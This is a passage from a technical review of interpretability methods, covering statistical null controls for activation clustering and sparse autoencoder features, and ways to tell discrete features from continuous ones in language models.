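The researchers linked each point to its nearest neighbours and searched for sets with low conductance, which is the share of a set's links that lead out of it. A set can have low conductance even if no gap separates it from the other points. Suppose points lie at equal distances along a line and each is linked to its ten nearest neighbours. A stretch of 300 points has 3,000 link ends, and only 30 of its links lead out, so its conductance is 0.01. Any other stretch of the same length has the same conductance. The effect is weaker in more dimensions because a set has more boundary relative to its size. A researcher can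 measure the effect by running the same search on points drawn from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the data.

Many of the 510 clusters are easy to interpret, such as one for the full stop that closes a mathematical statement and one for the comma in a list of email addresses. Some patterns are spread over several clusters, so 510 is not a count of distinct patterns. Three clusters contain the opening words of sentences, and another three contain the left brackets of functions. Gordon and colleagues report that half of the clusters match a sparse autoencoder latent in a larger Pythia model, and that the clusters stay coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. This is good evidence that the clusters are not quirks of one small network, but weaker evidence that there are boundaries between them, because models trained on the same text could also learn the same continuum.

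In a 2026 study of AI agents, HDBSCAN, the density-based method from the time-metaphor retest, labeled 77.1% of the points as noise. Any clusters it found therefore covered less than a quarter of the data, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that the data as a whole come in types. Those clusters also need to be compared with a null model, because HDBSCAN with its usual settings never puts all the data in one cluster. It treats a single bell-shaped cloud as either all noise or noise with a few chance clumps.

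### Why meaningful groups need not be separate

The most common evidence for a cluster, that its members have something in common, is weak. Nearby activations tend to come from similar inputs, so almost any compact region will look meaningful. Suppose a model represents people's ages along a smooth curve and a researcher divides the activations into four groups with k-means. The groups might be children, young adults, the middle-aged and the old. They would be easy to name and would predict a lot about the text, but their boundaries would be arbitrary, and five groups would be just as easy to name.

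Variation within a group can matter as much as the group itself. In four of the models Abrahao examined, choosing the right token within one of the ten categories accounted for 59–64% of the prediction loss. A cluster test treats spread within a group as noise around a centre, but here much of that spread is contextual information the model needs to choose a token.

Researchers can judge more rigorously whether clusters are meaningful by mixing them with fake ones, called decoys, and asking a person or language model to tell them apart. In a study that applied k-means recursively, splitting each cluster into smaller ones, the judge succeeded about 97% of the time. The strength of this evidence depends on the decoys. If a decoy is a random collection of points, the judge only has to notice that its members have nothing in common, and the four age groups would pass easily.

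A harder decoy is a compact group of the same size that straddles the border between two claimed clusters. If the border is real, the group should look like a mixture of two things. If k-means merely cut a continuum such as age, a straddling group of people aged 35 to 45 will seem as coherent as the clusters on either side, and the judge should do little better than chance at telling them apart.

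### Clusters that come from the prompts

A gap in the activations may come from a gap in the inputs, even when the test is valid and the gap is real. This can happen when prompts mention only very low or very high temperatures. Similarly, the bird photographs show 200 species and nothing in between, so clusters in the activations could reflect the list of species as much as the way the classifier represents birds.

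Prompt sets written from templates are a more serious problem, because the wording can create clusters that seem to reflect meaning. Abdullaev and colleagues divided a model's activations on harmful requests into ten clusters and labelled each by its theme. All four sample requests in the cluster labelled as theft and fraud planning begin with "Outline a", and all four in the cluster for deception and misinformation begin with "Write a". The model may well be grouping the requests by the kind of harm, but it may also be grouping them by the kind of document requested, or just by the opening verb. These samples are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and a cluster test would not help, because all three kinds of grouping would produce real clusters.

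The mix of sources has a similar effect. Gordon and colleagues drew the same number of tokens from each of 13 collections, including computer code, scientific papers and legal documents. Formats that are rare in ordinary text therefore make up a much larger share of the sample, and may become numerous enough to form their own clusters. Their theory predicts that clusters come from patterns in the data to which the model has become sensitive, so the number of clusters depends on both the model and the sample.

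A researcher can separate wording from meaning by writing a request on every topic in every template. With 10 templates and 50 topics, that gives 500 prompts in which no topic is tied to a particular wording. If the clusters follow the templates, each will contain all 50 topics, which shows that they reflect wording rather than kinds of request. The researcher can also subtract each template's average activation and see whether any clusters remain. If they do, the next step is to test them on templates left out of the analysis. The effective sample size for this test is closer to the number of templates than to the number of prompts, because prompts that share a template are not independent, just as tokens from one document are not.

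Crossing the templates doesn't help if the topics leave gaps. The researcher then needs intermediate prompts, such as requests that combine two supposed kinds. If their activations fill the space between the clusters evenly, the gap came from the original selection of prompts.

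## Sparse autoencoder features against random controls

A covariance-matched Gaussian shows what a clustering method returns when the data have no clusters. Sparse autoencoders need other null models, because the claim is usually that a network learned certain features during training and that the autoencoder found them. Researchers have therefore compared latents with those from untrained networks and from autoencoders in which some parts stay random.

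### Testing against randomised networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with an untrained network into a test that works for any interpretability method:

1. Run the method on the trained network and compute a score. For a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations, the score could be its accuracy.
2. Make B randomised versions of the network.
3. Run the same method on each version and compute the same score.
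4. Compute the p-value:

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 randomised networks score at least as high as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. The 1 added to both numbers counts the trained network itself. Under the null hypothesis, it is one more random network and is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so p is 0.05 or below at most 5% of the time, however many randomised networks are used. But with B randomised networks, p cannot be lower than 1/(B + 1), which is about 0.048 for 20 networks and 0.0099 for 100.

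That minimum p-value makes the test impractical for individual latents. With a Bonferroni correction for 16,384 latents, a researcher would have to train autoencoders on about 328,000 randomised networks before any latent could reach significance. In practice, researchers compare a summary of the whole dictionary, such as its average score.

There are several ways to randomise, and they answer different questions:

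| Randomised version | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| All weights redrawn | Whether the result depends on training at all |
| Layers redrawn, token embeddings kept | Whether the layers add anything to the vectors that represent the input tokens |
| One block of layers redrawn | Whether the result depends on what that block learned |
| Activations rotated at random | Whether the result depends on individual neurons |
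| Partly trained checkpoint | Whether the result appears only late in training |
| Labels shuffled | Whether activations and labels are related beyond chance |

The choice of null has to suit the method. Rotation preserves all distances and angles, so k-means and sparse autoencoders would give nearly the same results on rotated activations as on the originals. Failing to beat that null would therefore not be evidence against discrete structure.

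Correcting for multiple tests removes the chance correlations in the randomised BERT described earlier. A probe on that network also predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance, and the correction does not remove this result because the information is present in the network. Random layers still pass on which words a review contains, and a word like "terrible" predicts the label.

One study compared a normally trained BERT with 100 randomised copies. Probes for sentiment beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained model, but did not differ significantly from probes on the randomised copies at any layer. At the 0.05 level, this means at least five of the 100 copies did as well as the trained model at each layer. Probes for parts of speech beat the randomised copies only in the middle layers. The other layers do contain information about parts of speech,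 but much of it is already in the token embeddings.

In an experiment on place locations, the trained network did pass. For the control, the researchers kept Pythia-160M's embeddings and randomised its other layers. A probe for latitude and longitude explained about 45% of the variance from the embeddings alone and about 38% after the last randomised layer. The trained model did better, scoring about 25 standard deviations above the randomised versions in its final layers, but most of the probe's success still came from the embeddings.

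### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made the same kind of comparison for sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and randomised them in three ways. In the first, they redrew each weight matrix from a Gaussian with the mean and variance of the trained matrix. In the second, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings. In the third, they used the model's weights from before training.

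They then measured how easy the latents were to explain. For 100 latents from each autoencoder, a language model read the passages that activated the latent most, wrote an explanation, and used it to judge whether highlighted tokens in other passages activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer networks. Measures of reconstruction quality were also often similar for trained and randomised networks.

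A further control shows that the scores depend on tokens having consistent representations. When Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, the scores fell to near chance. In the randomised networks, where tokens stay consistent, most latents responded to only one or a few tokens, such as "trainers" or "papers", which makes them very easy to explain.

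In a sense, those latents are correct, because tokens are discrete and a random network that receives the same vector for every "papers" will tend to keep its activations for that word together. A latent for "papers" matches a real unit, but that unit comes from the text rather than from anything the network learned. A randomised transformer is therefore a good null model for claims that a network has learned some structure, but a poor one for claims that the structure is discrete.

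Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and randomised networks with another measure, how widely each latent's activity spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased from layer to layer, while in randomised models the latents stayed tied to a few tokens. Only the trained models had latents that were active on many different tokens and still matched their explanations. The researchers object to treating a high average score as proof that the latents reflect learned computation, but given these results they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained networks.

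### Dictionaries with random parts

An alternative to randomising the network is to build data with known features and check whether the dictionary recovers them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each synthetic activation from about 20 of them. They trained four popular kinds of autoencoder with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time. On the more realistic version of the data, in which some features were common and most were rare, all four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active for every input, recovered 43%.

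These percentages count every feature equally, which makes the result look worse than it is. The features' frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million inputs to about 6 in 100, so the most common 7–9% of features account for 50–59% of all feature activity. The autoencoders recovered almost only the most common features, which is a problem for anyone looking for a rare behaviour, but those features make up a good part of a typical activation.

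When all features were equally common, three of the autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; one found 3 out of 3,200. TopK found 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to recover them, which makes the other three autoencoders' failure harder to excuse. But TopK may have succeeded partly because it had the right number of active latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite another synthetic experiment in which its recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when the number of latents allowed per input rose from 20 to 50.

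The true features of real activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with ones they had partly prevented from learning. In one baseline, they froze the directions and trained only the encoder, which determines when each latent is active. In another, they froze the encoder and trained the directions. In a third, "soft-frozen" baseline, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

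The headline scores are strikingly close. The baselines reached 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, 0.69 against 0.72 on predicting a concept from a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts. However, the figures for prediction and editing come from different baselines, as the results for one kind of autoencoder on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B show:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Prediction from one latent | Editing |
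|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No baseline matches the fully trained dictionary on every measure, but the prediction scores are still worrying. The frozen directions in the table come from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the real activations, so they contain no individual features, yet they achieve 87% of the trained dictionary's advantage over random guessing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

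The soft-frozen baseline is less random than it sounds because it leaves room for a great deal of learning. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that point. In this model's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a minimum cosine of 0.95, which limits the new component to about 0.31. The editing score fell only to 0.68 and the prediction score to 0.64, so even small adjustments can improve results on these benchmarks substantially.

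Together, these experiments show that a good score does not establish that the latents are real features, but they do not show that trained latents are arbitrary. In 30 comparisons across layers and models, fully trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance every time. They were significantly better at prediction in 21 comparisons and at editing in 20, even though each comparison used only three random seeds and so had little statistical power. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods rather than a judgment on sparse autoencoders.

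### Controlling the share of false discoveries

Researchers often search a dictionary for latents related to one topic, such as sentiment. The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false discovery, which is very strict if dozens of latents really are related to the topic. A common alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false discoveries among everything selected. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, does this with model-X knockoffs, which are fake copies of the latents:

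1. For each latent, generate a knockoff that has the same correlations with the other latents, without using the labels.
2. Fit one model that predicts the label from all the latents and all the knockoffs.
3. For each latent, compute W, the size of its weight in the model minus the size of its knockoff's weight.
4. Find the smallest threshold t that satisfies the condition below, and select every latent with W ≥ t.

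(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ q

If a latent adds nothing to the prediction, it is interchangeable with its knockoff, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones come from latents that add nothing. The researcher chooses q, the target false discovery rate.

Enkhbayar kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation out of 32,768 in Pythia-70M. Using labels for 4,096 film-review sentences and q = 0.1, the method selected 129 of the 512, or about 25%. If the method's assumptions hold, no more than about 13 of the 129 should be false discoveries on average.

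The main assumption is that the researcher knows the joint distribution of the latents. Enkhbayar approximates it with a Gaussian, but a latent's strength is never negative and often exactly zero. One of the ten highest-ranked latents was active on only 5% of the sentences. Its Gaussian knockoff would almost never be zero, so the two are not interchangeable and the 10% limit is no longer guaranteed. Keeping only the most active latents also excludes rare ones before testing.

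The test checks whether a latent helps to predict sentiment when all the other latents are already in the model. A latent for legal language could be real and fail this test, as could a sentiment latent that duplicates another. Enkhbayar therefore goes too far in concluding that the other 75% of the latents are noise or spurious correlations. Enkhbayar also describes latents with strongly negative W as misleading, but the method relies on chance producing such values.

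Enkhbayar acknowledges that passing the test shows an association with the label, not a causal role. It also doesn't show that the latent is a separate unit. If a dictionary divided one sentiment scale into several arbitrary pieces, each piece could help predict the label and pass.

### Latents that recur across training runs

Another criterion is whether a latent reappears when researchers retrain the autoencoder. An early post, *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, compared dictionaries of 256 to 8,192 latents from a tiny language model. For each latent in a smaller dictionary, it reported the highest cosine similarity with any latent in a larger one. These scores had two peaks, near 1 and 0.3.

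The lower peak closely matched the scores of random vectors. A simple calculation predicts this, since the best match among 8,192 random directions in 128 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.33. The post speculates that the latents scoring near 1 are the real features. These latents made up more than 90% of the smallest dictionary but less than 25% of a dictionary of 4,096. The number of recurring latents still rose with dictionary size, because the dictionary grew faster than their share fell.

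The latents in the 96 GPT-2 autoencoders described earlier also fell into two groups, stable and unstable across random seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues counted a cosine of 0.7 or more as a match, whereas the best match among as many random directions as an autoencoder has latents would be only about 0.14. Explanations of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, against 11% for stable ones, while stable latents more often responded to phrases (32% against 4%). Unstable latents were also active less than half as often as stable ones.

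The share of latents that recur across seeds depends heavily on dictionary size. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that 93% matched across seeds in a dictionary of only 15 latents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that the share is often less than half for autoencoders in general.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, explain how some latents could fail to recur even if features are real. They assume that each activation is exactly a sum of a few "atoms" from a fixed set. They prove that if the atoms also occur in sufficiently varied combinations, no other dictionary can describe the activations as efficiently. A smaller dictionary should then recover the most common atoms, and larger ones should keep these and add rarer ones. On this account, the latents that fail to recur correspond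 to rarer atoms.

The tests of the theory used two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 latents had a match in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their latents, while at most 15% of principal components had matches across collections. This supports the theory, because agreement across different data is harder to explain as an artifact of the training procedure.

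Recurrence can also arise without discrete features, because a method can divide the data in the same arbitrary way on each run. Matching by cosine can be too easy if many latents crowd into a few dimensions. In ten dimensions, about 1 in 120 random directions has a cosine above 0.7 with any given direction, so two dictionaries with thousands of latents there would match almost completely. Crowding doesn't explain the whole GPT-2 result, since the stable latents spread over roughly 80% of the available dimensions, but it could explain local agreement, such as where latents tile a curve. A stricter comparison would train autoencoders with different seeds on covariance-matched Gaussian data and measure how many latents recur.

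A latent that fails to recur across runs may still correspond to something real. Gerasimov and colleagues built synthetic data in which the true features lay in a small number of dimensions. Autoencoders found the right region in every run but divided it differently each time, so they did not reliably recover the individual true features.

### When a test rejects every null

A criterion can pass all its null controls and still provide little evidence of what the accepted latents mean. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) demonstrates this with enrichment, a common way to label latents. The study used autoencoders trained on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. The researchers labelled each latent with the next token that was most over-represented when the latent was active, and accepted the label if the token was more than four times as common as usual.

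They tried this criterion on four kinds of fake latent in each of the four layers: a random direction, a latent with scrambled coordinates, a noisy copy of a real latent, and a latent that was almost never active. It rejected all 16. Even if these fakes were representative, a criterion that accepted 17% of fake latents would still have a 5% chance of rejecting all 16. The fakes were also fairly easy to reject, as the noisy copies kept little of the original's enrichment.

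The researchers then took the 150 most enriched latents from each layer and removed each one's contribution from the activations on text not used for labelling. If the label describes what the latent does, removing it should harm predictions of the labelled token more than other predictions. This happened for 45% of the 405 latents they could test, compared with 0.5% of control latents with similar activity but other labels. Enrichment is therefore informative, but more than half of the accepted labels failed this test.

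Some of those failures could be due to the removal test itself. The researchers checked this by applying the test to directions that should strongly affect a chosen token. These checks failed in Pythia-410M, so the results there are hard to interpret. In Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of the directions but supported only 40% of the enriched latents. A real latent may have a weaker effect than a direction chosen for its influence, so the test could still miss some real latents. The researchers therefore also tried activating latents where they were normally inactive, which supported 65% of the labels. Neither experiment found support for 30% of the labels.

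## Telling discrete features from pieces of a continuum

Even a latent that outperforms every random control may be one piece of a continuous range, like each of the ten latents on the character-count curve, and such pieces are easy to mistake for separate categories. To tell the difference, a researcher has to examine how the latents relate to one another, or what the model does as an activation moves from one latent's part of the range into the next.

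### Covering a circle with latents

Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1, and all times are equally common. A sparse autoencoder covers the circle with n latents in evenly spaced directions, and only one latent can be active at a time. If a point lies at an angle θ from the nearest direction, the best strength for that latent is cos θ, which leaves a squared error of sin² θ. Averaged over the circle, the error as a share of the total variance is

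unexplained share = ½ [1 − sin(2π/n) / (2π/n)]

| Latents on the circle | Time covered by each | Unexplained share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 hours | 18% |
| 8 | 3 hours | 5.0% |
| 16 | 90 minutes | 1.3% |
| 32 | 45 minutes | 0.3% |

Doubling the number of latents removes about three quarters of the remaining error, so a larger dictionary always yields more "features". A researcher with four latents might call them night, morning, afternoon and evening. Like the age groups discussed earlier, these have arbitrary boundaries, since rotating all the directions by the same angle leaves the error unchanged.

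The pieces appear because only one latent can be active for each point. If two can be active at once, four latents at right angles reconstruct every point exactly, so adding more cannot improve the fit. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) trained small autoencoders on points from a circle. With two latents, the autoencoder used both for every point. With ten, the directions spread out around the circle and only some latents were active for each point.

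### When tiling lowers the training loss

Most autoencoders allow several active latents, but the penalty on their total strength can also reward tiling. If the two nearest of n latents reconstruct each point on the circle exactly, their combined strength averages tan(π/n) / (π/n), which is 1.27 for four latents, 1.05 for eight and 1.01 for 16. Extra latents therefore keep lowering the loss after the reconstruction is perfect, though by less and less. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) found that training could assign dozens of latents to a single circle before the loss stopped improving.

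Latents that a dictionary uses to cover a continuum are unavailable for rarer features. Michaud and colleagues model this trade-off by assuming that the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to n^−β. The number of features found then grows in proportion to the dictionary size N if β is larger than α, but only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)) if β is smaller. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times as large finds only five times as many features. In one simulation where only the most common feature was a continuum, a dictionary of 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

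It is still unclear whether real autoencoders behave this way. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 on hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions. They suggest that α could be 0.5 to 0.7, because the frequencies of latents in two public autoencoders fall off with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74. But the exponent in their formula is 1 + α, so these figures would make α negative, whereas they assume it is positive.

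Their best evidence against large-scale tiling comes from varying the points' distance from the centre. Extra latents then stopped helping at about two per dimension, or four for a circle. The encoder's threshold is a likely reason. A latent is active when an activation extends far enough in some direction, which on a circle of fixed radius selects an arc. If the radius varies, the same threshold selects a wide arc at large radii and nothing at small ones, so narrow tiles no longer work. This result is encouraging because real features do vary in intensity. It may not apply to TopK autoencoders, though, because which latent is strongest can depend on the angle alone.

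Michaud and colleagues also looked for tiles in autoencoders trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B, by checking whether latents had neighbours pointing in almost the same direction. In some dictionaries, 10 to 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97, and in the one they examined closely, those neighbours were never active. This is evidence only against very fine tiling, because latents evenly spaced on a circle reach a cosine of 0.97 with their neighbours only when there are at least 26 of them.

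### Capture, shattering and dilution

A dictionary can represent a continuous range well without cutting it up. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three arrangements. (A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, such as the circle.) In capture, a fixed group S of latents, no larger than the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, reconstructs every point x on it to within a small error:

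‖x − Σ_{i∈S} fᵢ(x)dᵢ‖ ≤ ε

The alternatives are two kinds of tiling, which they call shattering and dilution:

| Arrangement | Latents active as the value changes | Couplings between latents |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The same small group, with changing strengths | Mostly positive |
| Shattering | A nearly separate set for each stretch | Strongly negative |
| Dilution | Overlapping sets, with no small group that is enough | Mixed |

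The couplings come from the Ising model, which physicists developed to study magnets. It describes each latent as on (sᵢ = 1) or off (sᵢ = −1) and gives each on-off pattern the probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_{i<j} Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ)

The term hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. A positive coupling Jᵢⱼ means that latents i and j tend to be active together once the other latents are taken into account, and a negative coupling means that they tend not to be.

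In synthetic data built from 48 known shapes, capture was best when about four latents were allowed per input. Allowing fewer led to shattering, and allowing more led to dilution. Bhalla and colleagues then studied five kinds of autoencoder trained on Llama-3.1-8B, using prompts about ages, temperatures, colours, dates and other continuous quantities. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions of each manifold, so they conclude that these autoencoders are in the dilution regime.

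The latents for years are hard to interpret. Some were active on years with the same last digit, and others on years in the same decade. Llama 3 splits a year such as 1987 into the tokens "198" and "7", and the researchers recorded the activation at the last token. A latent that is active on 1977, 1987 and 1997 may therefore be responding to the discrete token "7" rather than covering part of a timeline.

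The couplings can find groups of related latents without labels. On Llama, they recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as an unexpected one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. But they can't show that a group covers a continuum, because mutually exclusive categories also produce strong negative couplings. Latents for French, German and Italian text would rarely activate together, just like latents for cold, mild and hot weather. A better sign of a continuum is that inputs between two neighbouring latents activate both weakly, while latents further apart never activate together.

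### Days of the week on a circle

Engels and colleagues asked whether a two-dimensional feature can be broken into simpler parts. It might consist of two independent quantities, such as latitude and longitude, or of alternatives that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift breaks it up in either way. In practice, they measure how far a feature can be broken up in each way, using a separate index for each.

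The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates a and b over all rotations of the plane:

S(f) = min I(a; b)

Mutual information measures how much knowing one coordinate reduces uncertainty about the other, and is zero if they are independent. Engels and colleagues estimate it at 1,000 angles by sorting the points into a 40-by-40 grid. A low index means the feature separates into independent parts.

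The ε-mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a straight line:

M_ε(f) = max_{v,c} P(|v·f + c| < ε√E[(v·f + c)²])

With ε = 0.1, the band extends on each side of the line to a tenth of the points' typical distance from it. A high index suggests a mixture because many points then have almost no component in one direction.

Engels and colleagues sorted about 25,000 GPT-2 latents into 1,000 groups by the similarity of their directions, and scored each group by a combination of the two indices. They had already picked out by eye three groups that formed circles. The days of the week ranked 9th, the months 28th and the years of the twentieth century 15th. With a different combination of the indices, the months fell to 105th while the other two stayed near the top.

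The ranking shows that the indices can help researchers find interesting groups, but it is not a significance test. The grid estimate is biased upwards when there are few points, which could make rare groups look less separable than they are. In theory the index is zero for a Gaussian, because some rotation always makes the coordinates independent. Running the procedure on Gaussian data with the same covariance and number of points would therefore show how high the index goes by chance.

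Neither the mixture index nor the separability index tests whether a feature is continuous. The mixture index is about 22% for points spread evenly around a circle. For seven tight clusters spaced equally around the circle, it is 2/7, or about 29%, because a line can pass through two of them. One coordinate almost determines the other in both cases, so the separability index is high for both. The days of the week are a multidimensional feature, but they also form seven discrete groups with nothing between them, at least for text that names only whole days.

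To test whether the gaps come from the text, the researchers gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The activations moved along the circle towards Sunday for the early phrases and towards Tuesday for the late ones. So the model can represent points between the days, and the seven clusters appear partly because ordinary text rarely refers to those points.

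### A search for belief geometries

A triangle raises the same problem as a circle. Suppose a model is unsure which of three states applies, such as three styles of writing. It could represent its belief as a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners and mixed beliefs inside. Small transformers trained on sequences from processes with hidden states do this. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) looked for such shapes in Gemma-2-9B, where nobody knows the hidden states in advance.

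The method groups latents with related directions and fits a triangle, or a similar shape with more corners, to each group's contribution to the activations. This produced 13 candidates. For null clusters, Levinson grouped latents at random and kept the three groups that passed the same geometric screening. On a small model with five known hidden processes, the method recovered all five and explained an average of 61% of the variance in their belief states.

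A triangle can also appear when latents merely tile a region, so Levinson added a prediction test. For 50 tokens, a linear model predicted each token's log-probability from a point's position in the triangle, and other models did so from one latent at a time. If the position predicts better than the best single latent, Levinson takes this as ruling out tiling. Five of the 13 candidates passed, either near the corners or in the interior, and two passed in both places. None of the null clusters passed. (A table caption in the paper says that one did, but the figures in the table show otherwise.)

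This evidence is weaker than it appears. If real and null clusters were equally likely to pass, all five passes would still fall among the 13 candidates about 29% of the time. The comparison was also harder for the null clusters because their best single latent came from a larger pool. They contained 51, 47 and 17 latents, while the candidates contained 4 to 26. The p-values below 10⁻¹⁴ were calculated as if the 50 tokens were independent, but the tokens' probabilities come from the same passages.

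Passing the test does not rule out tiling either. A position in a triangle has two free coordinates, which gives it an advantage over any single latent. If three latents covered a straight line and a token's log-probability rose steadily along it, the coordinates would predict the rise better than a latent that is active on only a third of the line. A fairer test would compare the two coordinates with two latents.

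Levinson also tried to steer the model's text towards each corner. The null clusters scored 0.15 to 0.36, which overlaps with most of the candidates' scores. The highest score, 0.42, belonged to a candidate that had also passed the prediction test, the only case where prediction and intervention agreed. But of the five candidates that passed the prediction test, it was the only one with the recognisable corners required for the steering test, so no other agreement was possible. With eight candidates in the steering test, it had a one in eight chance of coming first by luck.

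That candidate's corners seem to correspond to third-person, first-person and second-person text. A language model could not reliably recognise the second-person corner, though most of the examples near any corner were near that one. The triangle also predicted no better than a single latent in the interior, where mixed beliefs should be. There is still a reasonable case for an axis between first and third person, which does not require a triangle or three discrete states. Levinson calls the findings preliminary and says confirming them would need data with known hidden states.

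### Features of the activations and features of the model

A correct description of the activations may not describe the units the model uses. GPT-2 arranges the days of the week in a circle, but it solved only 8 of 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is", about as many as the 7 expected from random guessing. The circle is a feature of the activations, but these results do not show that later computations depend on it.

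The structure found in activations can differ from the structure the model uses. Activations inherit patterns from the data, including patterns the model doesn't use. If taller people in the data are usually heavier, activations that carry height and weight will lie near a curve, even if the model uses the two numbers independently. Where a model does use a curve, it may need fine distinctions on one stretch and coarse ones elsewhere. An autoencoder places its latents wherever they best reduce its loss, so their spacing may not match those distinctions.

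Optimising for sparsity can also produce the wrong units. Suppose later layers use a word's language (French or German) separately from its part of speech (noun or verb). A dictionary could have one latent for each of these four properties, with two active per word. It could instead have latents for "French noun", "French verb", "German noun" and "German verb", with only one active per word. The second dictionary is sparser, so training may produce it even though the model never uses those combinations as units. The activations the dictionary is trained on are not enough to show which units later layers use.

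The usual way to test a proposed feature is to change it and see how the output changes. Engels and colleagues did this for weekday problems in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which solved 31 and 29 of the 49 problems, respectively. They moved the activation to another day's position on the circle that represents the weekdays and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation.

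*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that an intervention can work by activating a dormant pathway, so a successful intervention doesn't prove that the model normally uses the feature. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is −1 or 1 depending on the input but has no effect on the output. The second affects the output but is always 0 on real inputs. A researcher picks the diagonal direction between them and, for an input at (−1, 0), replaces its component along that diagonal with the one from (1, 0), which gives (0, 1). The second coordinate is no longer 0, so the output changes and the diagonal looks like the feature behind the behaviour, although the model never uses it on real inputs.

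This objection applies less to the weekday circle, because Engels and colleagues repeated the experiment with a plane they found by grouping autoencoder latents, without reference to the task. In layer 8 of Mistral, this plane was about 78% as effective as the one they had fitted to the task. A plane chosen this way is unlikely to line up with a dormant pathway by accident.

### Activation plateaus

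Another approach looks for boundaries in the model's response, without first choosing a dictionary. The plateaus described earlier, with their abrupt switches in output, seem to provide such boundaries. Stefan Heimersheim (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, compared real GPT-2 activations with random ones from a covariance-matched Gaussian. He rotated each activation towards random directions, keeping its length fixed. The output barely changed until a real activation had been rotated by about 40 degrees, whereas it began to change immediately when a random one was rotated.

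The matched Gaussian is a good control because isotropic noise affected the model very differently in the same report. The result shows that the model is unusually stable around real activations, but not that this stability protects discrete features. Heimersheim acknowledges that it may only mean that GPT-2 behaves strangely on activations unlike those it normally computes. He also reported that the model is more sensitive to movement towards another real activation than towards a random one, but later lost confidence in this result because a better baseline might explain much of the difference.

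If latents were the units behind the plateaus, activations assembled from latents should have plateaus too. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that these activations have less pronounced plateaus than real ones. A list of active latents therefore leaves out something that affects how the model responds. This could be because the latents are not the right units, or because real units occur only in certain combinations and strengths.

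*Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge* (2025) traced where plateaus come from by blending the activations of pairs of prompts in GPT-2 Large, such as "The house was big" and "The house was in". The plateaus became flatter and the boundary between them sharper with each additional layer between the blend and the measurement. Fixing the outputs of the MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that process one token at a time) at their averages removed the plateaus completely, while doing the same to the attention blocks had little effect.

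Because of this gradual sharpening, an abrupt switch can arise without a discrete mechanism in any one layer. For example, if each layer applies the gentle curve 3t² − 2t³ to a value t between 0 and 1, the slope at the midpoint is 1.5 for one layer but about 58 for ten layers in sequence, so the combined curve looks like a step. Janiak and colleagues likewise report that the stable regions become more defined in larger models and later in training.

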